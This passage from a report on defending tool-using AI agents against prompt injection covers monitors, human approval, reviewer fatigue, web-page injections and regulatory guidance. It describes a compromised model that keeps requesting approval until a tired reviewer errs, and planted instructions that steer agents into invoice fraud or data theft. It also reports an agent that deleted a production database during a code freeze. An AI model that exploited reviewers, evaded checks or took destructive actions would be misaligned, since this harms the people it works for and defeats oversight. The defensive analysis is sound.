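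A check can also crash or receive data it can't read. If it then allows the call, it *fails open*. If it blocks the call, it *fails closed*, as LeanGuard does. On τ²-bench, LeanGuard blocked 1,702 calls, 72 of them because the surrounding software mishandled the precision of prices. If it had failed open, those 72 calls would have gone through unchecked.

### Harmless steps that add up

A monitor that judges each call separately may allow a series of calls that together do something forbidden. According to *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), the information needed to judge an action "may not be located in the action". Opening a customer list and e-mailing a supplier are both ordinary actions, but an agent that does one and then the other may be leaking the list. In a milder example from the LeanGuard audit, the monitor had no rule for the limit on the total extra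 data that agents may add to a customer's phone line.

Monitors whose rules refer to earlier calls can stop sequences someone has anticipated, but nobody can list every dangerous combination. Twenty tools give 400 possible sequences of two calls and 8,000 of three, before counting different arguments, and an attacker may spread the steps over several sessions. None of the monitor studies measured attacks that combine several calls separately from other attacks, so it is unclear how common they would be in practice.

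### How well people review an agent's requests

A person can notice a false report or a suspicious sequence that no rule covers. In the simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, once the agent had read untrusted text, a reviewer approved or refused every write call that the strictest monitor let through. This cut the compromised model's success rate from 23.1% to 8.7% and mean harm from 0.69 to 0.26. The reviewer received about 0.57 requests per ordinary task. Reviewing only the most dangerous kinds of call brought no benefit, because the monitor had already blocked the forbidden ones.

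The simulated reviewer gets tired. The probability of recognising a forbidden call is

*h* = 0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3*L*) × 0.93ᵏ

where *L* is the average number of approval requests per ordinary task and *k* is the number of earlier attempts and requests by the attacker. With *L* at 0.6, the reviewer recognises 74% of forbidden calls on the first request but only 36% on the eleventh. A compromised model that asks ten times in a row gets at least one approval 99.8% of the time.

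With a reviewer and no monitor, the compromised model eventually carried out a severe action in every episode. Even when the simulated reviewer never tired, it did so in 92.6% of episodes, because it could keep asking until the reviewer made a mistake. Aljumaily and colleagues therefore tested an *approval budget*, under which code refuses all further requests after a fixed number in one episode:

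| Requests allowed per episode | Severe actions, reviewer alone | Mean harm, reviewer alone | Mean harm, reviewer behind the strictest monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3% | 2.25 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 37.4% | 4.40 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 73.2% | 7.59 | 0.24 |
| 8 | 97.8% | 9.80 | 0.24 |
| No limit | 100% | 10.00 | 0.24 |

The 0.24 and the earlier 0.26 come from separate runs of the same set-up. A budget of one request lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by about 4 percentage points with the reviewer alone, and by half a point with the monitor in place. The budget helps a great deal when the reviewer is the only defence, but the monitor still provides most of the protection.

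Real reviewers appear much less careful than the simulated one. According to the software site Hyrax, human testers in an Anthropic test caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%) proposed by a coding agent. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier caught 89%. Catching only 17% of false reports would reduce the simulated success rate from 23.1% to about 19% at best.

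That test may underestimate how well an office worker would do, since an unfamiliar account number is easier to question than a long command. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which supported a change to its own product. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts were probably for safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Hyrax adds that users reject 39% of the agent's plans. They may read plans more carefully, but they may also reject plans for being poor rather than dangerous.

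The content of the approval prompt matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, and user review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a user who sees only a short command to run a script can't tell what the script does. People mostly file such reports when something has gone wrong, so these numbers don't show how often approval fails overall.

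Repeated approval isn't good evidence of what a user wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that their oversight varied with risk, trust and time pressure, and suggests that repeated approval may be a sign of fatigue. An application that turned ten quick approvals into a standing permission could make a tired user's mistake permanent. The study recommends showing users more clearly what the consequences of an action are and whether it can be reversed.

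Even when a reviewer is careful, the action carried out may differ from the one approved. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites research on this problem, called "approval laundering". LeanGuard addresses it by binding each approval to the exact tool call.

### Blocked work and the pressure to loosen the rules

A check that stops a legitimate call can also block later work in the same task. In CapLite, the first refusal, request for confirmation or tool error stops all the remaining write calls in the task. An office that asked its agent to pay five suppliers might find that the agent had paid only two. Xu and colleagues attribute 84 failed tasks mainly to requests for confirmation that nobody answered. The undefended agent completed 41 of those 84 tasks without asking the user anything.

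Attackers can also cause stoppages deliberately. If every alarm ends the run, anyone who can send the office an obviously malicious e-mail may be able to stop the agent from handling genuine invoices. Aljumaily and colleagues exclude denial of service from their threat model, so their low harm scores don't measure this risk.

Users who lose enough work to the check will look for a way around it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two ways users avoid constant prompts. They can run the agent in a sandbox, which is safe but needs configuring for each new capability, or disable all permission prompts, which is unsafe in most situations. In the 290 reports, many of the users who had switched on automatic approval accepted the risk to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

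A strict monitor can protect people less than a milder one if many users switch it off. Suppose the strict monitor stops 99% of attacks but a third of users switch it off, while the milder one stops 90% and everyone keeps it on. Across all users, the strict monitor stops 66% of attacks and the milder one stops 90%.

Writing permissions in advance reduces prompts, but *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites earlier findings that such permissions may not fit a later situation. Someone will then have to change them, often while a task is waiting. The safer change is narrow, such as allowing payments to one new supplier up to a fixed amount. Allowing payments to any account would also let the task continue, but would remove the protection against the invoice fraud.

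### What else reduces each risk

Controls on what the agent can reach keep working when a filter fails. In Help Net Security's *LLM agent security needs more than guardrails*, Madhu Shashanka of the security company Concentric AI points out that an agent can't leak a file it can't read. He also suggests a separate identity for each agent, a log of all its tool calls, and a person's approval before anything irreversible. A log alone does little to prevent a fraudulent payment, because the money may be gone before anyone reads the log. If the bank holds new payments for a day, the office has a chance to check the log and cancel the payment.

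| Risk | What filtering does | What else reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| False content in a permitted call | Limits recipients and files but leaves most text unchecked | Drafts that a person sends; comparison with trusted records; logs that help the office correct errors |
| Harmful answer without a write call | A call monitor does nothing; a filter on answers may catch some cases | No access to data the task doesn't need; separation of the answering model from untrusted text |
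| Missing or wrong rules | Enforces the rules, including their gaps | Fewer tools; spending limits at the bank; delayed payments |
| Poisoned tool descriptions | Fixed rules may still limit the arguments; model-written rules may fail too | Reviewed copies of descriptions; isolation of untrusted tool servers |
| Calls that bypass the check | Nothing | Bank credentials that only the monitor holds; no general shell; comparison of bank and monitor logs |
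| A check that breaks | Blocks the call if it fails closed, allows it if it fails open | Failing closed for irreversible actions; alerts when the check stops working |
| Harmless steps that add up | Stops only sequences that the rules anticipate | No agent with both sensitive data and an outside channel; limits on totals; logs across sessions |
| Tired or misled reviewers | Reduces the number of requests they see | An approval budget; clear prompts; reversible actions |
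| Blocked legitimate work | Causes it | Narrow exceptions; a person who can finish the task; checks only on consequential calls |

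## What deployed agents show, and what official guidance asks for

Nearly all the attack rates so far come from simulated mailboxes and banks, and there is much less evidence from outside the laboratory. Google has searched public web pages for hostile instructions, and security organisations have listed agents that went wrong, but neither source includes an attack rate for small models.

### Injections on public web pages

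Google searched Common Crawl, an archive of monthly snapshots that each cover 2 to 3 billion web pages, for text written to steer AI systems that read it. Its researchers first looked for phrases common in such text, but most of the matches came from research papers and articles about prompt injection. They therefore had Google's Gemini model judge whether each passage was out of place on its page, then checked the results by hand.

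Some of the genuine injections were pranks that told assistants to change their tone. Others told assistants to recommend the website's business over its competitors, or tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number aimed to steal data, and others tried to make the reader's computer delete its files. Google considered these attacks crude and attributed most of them to individual website owners who were experimenting or joking.

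The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't publish the counts behind that percentage, so it is hard to interpret. A rise from 25 pages to 33 could easily be chance, but a rise from 2,500 to 3,300 could not. The snapshots also vary in size, so a raw count could rise just because the later snapshot was bigger.

Even an exact count would only measure attempts. An attack succeeds only if an agent visits the page, follows the instructions in the text and carries out the action, and Google measured none of those steps. AI News' *Google warns malicious web pages poisoning AI agents* (2026) nevertheless reported that public pages "are actively hijacking enterprise AI agents".

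The scan may also have missed many attacks. It looked for known phrases, and Common Crawl leaves out private e-mail, most social media and anything behind a login. The invoice fraudster would put the instruction in an e-mail, so a small number of attacks on web pages is little evidence that an agent reading an office inbox is safe.

The scan does show that strangers already plant instructions where agents will read them. Google expects this to become more common, partly because hijacked systems were once too unreliable to carry out an attacker's instructions and are now more capable. Small models have also improved at calling tools, so they are becoming more worthwhile targets.

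### Incidents involving real products

OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, based its list of ten risks for agents partly on incidents such as EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made AI assistants leak data silently, and Amazon Q, in which an agent used legitimate tools destructively. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by the security vendor Cycode, adds that EchoLeak needed no click from the victim and that Amazon Q's coding assistant had more than 950,000 installs. It also lists an agent from the software company Replit that deleted a production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything.

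EchoLeak is the clearest case of an agent hijacked through content it read. But Cycode identifies it by a CVE number, a catalogue number for a software flaw, which shows that theft was possible but not how often it happened. The 950,000 installs likewise measure how many people could have been exposed. Cycode mentions no attacker in the Replit case, which seems closer to the unprompted mistakes small models made in the tests described earlier.

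OWASP and Cycode name the products but don't identify the models or give their sizes. All three incidents involved commercial services, which probably ran on large hosted models, so they are not evidence about a 4-billion-parameter model on an office computer.

Comparing hijacking rates by model size would require the number of hijackings for each model, the number of agents running it and, ideally, how much hostile text those agents read. Suppose the public record held ten hijackings of agents with large models and one of an agent with a small model. If there were 50 times as many agents with large models, the small ones would have been hijacked at five times the rate. Neither Google's scan nor these lists of incidents include the figures needed for this calculation.

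Hijackings of local agents are also less likely to become public. No hosting company sees the calls, and the office may notice only that money is missing. The small number of known incidents with small models is therefore little evidence that they are safer.

### A framework that warns against small models

OpenClaw is software that lets people run their own agent and talk to it through chat applications. In its official documentation, *Prompt injection* gives this warning about model size for agents that have tools or read untrusted content: "Do not run those workloads on weak model tiers." It says smaller models are usually fine for a chat assistant with trusted input and no tools.

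Users who have to run a smaller model anyway should give it read-only tools, access to as few files as possible and a strict list of what it may do. They should also sandbox every session and switch off web search and browsing unless they tightly control the inputs. Under these rules, the office's agent could still summarise the printing firm's invoice from a local copy but could not pay it.

The precautions are sensible, but the evidence for singling out small models is weak. The documentation cites the public competition described earlier, which included no small models. It also states that robustness rose with capability within a model family, which was true of the Claude models but not of Qwen3 or Gemma 4 on AgentDojo. A user who followed the advice by replacing Gemma-4-E2B with Gemma-4-12B would get a more capable agent, but attackers hijacked the 12B model far more often in that test.

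OpenClaw treats the choice of model as only the first layer of defence. It warns that adaptive attackers still get past strong defences, and it recommends enforcing limits outside the model wherever the user could not accept the damage from a successful attack. These limits include tool policies, command approval, sandboxing and restrictions on who can contact the agent.

The software's default settings are looser than this advice. Sandboxing is off unless the user turns it on, and without it, commands run by default on the machine that hosts the agent. Agents can also message one another unless the user restricts messaging. This includes the separate agent with no tools that OpenClaw recommends for reading strangers' e-mail and passing on a summary. That summary can contain the fraudster's account number, so the main agent's payments still need a check.

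Running a model locally adds a risk unrelated to its size. Some self-hosted model servers can treat text in an e-mail as the markers that separate system instructions from other content, so a stranger's message could pass as a system instruction. OpenClaw removes the markers of several common model families before the text reaches the model. According to OpenClaw, OpenAI and Anthropic do their own filtering. An office that writes its own agent software around a local model would have to remove the markers itself.

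### What official bodies recommend or require

The most detailed official advice is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which it wrote with five other cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced it on 1 May 2026. The British agency, the National Cyber Security Centre, had already published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C, its technical director for platforms research.

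TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* calls the principle behind OWASP's list "least agency". In the United States, the federal standards institute, NIST (2026), has begun work on agent security by asking the public for information. Of these, only the European Union's AI Act is law, and the European Commission's *Article 15* sets out the Act's requirements for robustness and cybersecurity.

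| Source | Central wording | Check outside the model? | Binding? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | "a centralised policy decision point for each request" | Yes | No | The agent's privileges and the impact of the action |
| David C | "deterministic (non-LLM) safeguards that constrain the actions of the system" | Yes, and one that isn't a language model | No | The agent's tools and who wrote the content it reads |
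| OWASP, as described by TechRepublic | "minimum autonomy required to perform safe, bounded tasks" | Yes, in the form of enforced privileges and human oversight | No | The agent's autonomy and privileges |
| NIST | A request for information, with no requirement | No | No | Not applicable |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" | Not specified | Yes, for high-risk systems, from December 2027 | What the system is for |

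None of these depends on the size of the model. OpenClaw's warning does, although it also takes into account whether the agent has tools.

### The advice from cyber agencies

A policy decision point is a component that decides whether each request is allowed, much like the reference monitor that Anderson's panel proposed in 1972. The six agencies illustrate the need for one with a hypothetical procurement agent that has broad access to a company's finances, e-mail and contracts. The company checks the agent's permissions only when it deploys the agent. An attacker who compromises a minor tool that the agent uses inherits the agent's privileges and can approve payments without setting off an alarm. The logs look normal because every action carries the agent's trusted identity.

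The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also want a person to approve high-impact actions in advance. They say the system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, so that the agent can't skip approval for a payment it judges minor. They also recommend constraints that the agent can't override, and systems that stop and refer uncertain cases to a person.

Taken literally, the guidance rules out the invoice agent, at least if it can make payments. The agencies say organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", and for repetitive work should consider simplifying or dropping the process instead. The controls on high-impact actions still make sense, because an agent approved for summaries may later get a payment tool. The agencies also want mechanisms that stop an agent from drifting into riskier work.

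The evidence is weaker for some of the agencies' recommendations, such as having a second agent check new tasks against policy and letting several agents jointly approve actions of moderate risk. The tests of guard models described earlier are a reason for caution, since text that fools one model can fool another. The guidance also doesn't explain how to write rules for a request that a worker has just typed in ordinary language, the problem Progent and CapLite tried to solve.

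David C argues that defences that detect injections, train models to ignore them or mark text as data can reduce the risk but may never remove it, because a model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Developers can fully enforce that distinction to prevent SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Gavish (2026), who writes from inside Google, similarly says in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that the threat is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on".

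The British post recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, the model's privileges should drop to that person's level. A stranger who e-mails the office isn't allowed to make payments, so an agent that has just read the stranger's e-mail shouldn't be allowed to either. This stops the invoice fraud without anyone having to detect it. It also stops the agent from paying a genuine invoice it has just read, so the office would need a person or a separate component to make the payment.

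He also recommends logging failed tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. That fits the e-mail contest described earlier, in which even the successful teams needed many attempts on average. An office that investigated its first few refused payments might stop the attacker well before a payment went through. He concludes that a language model may be unsuitable for a system that can't tolerate the risk remaining after these measures.

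### The OWASP list and NIST's consultation

"Least agency" extends the principle of least privilege by limiting how much an agent can do unsupervised, as well as what it can access. An agent might need permission to make payments but no freedom to choose when to make them. According to TechRepublic, OWASP's remedies include operational constraints, strict input validation, least-privilege enforcement and human oversight. Microsoft, which helped with the list, says that agents' failures lead to bad outcomes and rarely just "bad output".

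NIST is at an earlier stage. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a request for information on AI agent security on 8 January 2026, noting that agents may be susceptible to hijacking. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for AI Agents* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that agents bring new threats and that existing security practices still apply but need adapting. Respondents also said that security concerns were holding back adoption, and they wanted government guidance on implementation. The summary suggests that many organisations don't yet know how to turn general principles into a working system, though it imposes no duties.

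### What the EU AI Act covers

Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems, meaning those for sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as screening job applicants, and products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The duty starts on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*. Lawmakers postponed the duty this summer, and the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendments are in force.

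An agent that pays a printing firm's invoices is probably in neither group. An agent that scores job applications is probably in the first. David C uses one as an example of indirect injection, in which a candidate hides an instruction in their CV to approve the application. The Act would therefore require protection for an agent that may have no write tools, but not for one that can empty the office's bank account. This makes sense for a law about health, safety and fundamental rights, but deployers can't use the Act's categories to decide which tool calls need a check.

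For covered systems, the European Commission's text requires measures "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Where appropriate, these should prevent, detect and respond to attacks such as inputs designed to make the model err. The text doesn't name prompt injection, but the general duty to resist manipulation by outsiders seems broad enough to include it. A company could argue that a well-trained model satisfies the duty without an external check, but it would have to show that training alone is appropriate to the risk. That would be difficult for an agent with a dangerous tool, because trained models have failed under adaptive attack.

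Technical standards are supposed to settle such questions, but they are late. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites this delay as one reason for postponing the duties. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, had already identified shortcomings in the provisions and hoped their analysis would help those writing the standards.

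EU lawmakers were more specific elsewhere in the same regulation. It bans AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, if the provider has not taken adequate precautions. The recital that explains the ban includes "runtime prompt guardrails", filters and output controls among the possible precautions. The ban doesn't cover tool calls. It applies from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

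### Who is responsible for a downloaded model

When an office rents an agent from a vendor, the vendor can build the check and the contract can settle who pays if it fails. If the office instead downloads an open-weight model and runs it with a free software framework, the model's developer, the framework's author and the office share responsibility.

The model's developer can train it to resist injections and publish test results for each attack route. But the developer doesn't know which tools the office will connect, and can't add a filter to copies people have already downloaded. The European Parliament and Council recognised a similar limit in the rules on intimate images. Under those rules, a provider's duties after someone gets around its safeguards depend partly on how it released the system, including whether it was open source.

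The framework's author controls the default settings and the point where the application executes a call. OpenClaw leaves most of the responsibility to the person who runs it. Its security model assumes one trusted operator and includes a warning that if several people can message an agent with tools, each can steer it with the same permissions. An office that added its payment agent to a shared Slack channel would therefore give everyone in the channel some influence over its bank account.

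The six agencies divide the work in a similar way, directing their advice on design mainly to developers and their advice on deployment, privileges and human approval to vendors and operators. An office without a vendor has to do the vendor's share too. If it also wrote the software that connects the model to its tools, it has to do the developer's share as well.

The same overlap could arise under the AI Act. Orrick describes providers as those who develop AI systems and deployers as those who use them. An office that built its own CV-screening agent from a downloaded model would be doing both, so it might have to meet Article 15's design requirements itself. That would depend partly on who put the system into service and under whose name.

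An office that uses an ordinary payment agent should have final responsibility for the check. It chose to connect the bank account, it holds the credentials, and only it knows which suppliers it wants to pay. But a small office may have picked a small local model to save money and may have nobody who can write a monitor. Such an office will probably keep the software's default settings.

That is a strong reason to expect more from framework authors. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend safe defaults, and OpenClaw's optional sandbox falls short of that. A framework could block every call to a new tool until the user has marked the tool as read-only or set rules for its use, so an office that never opened the settings would have an agent that can't pay anyone. Framework authors could reply that they give their work away and can't foresee every tool that users will add,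 but a framework with this default wouldn't need to recognise a payment tool to block it.
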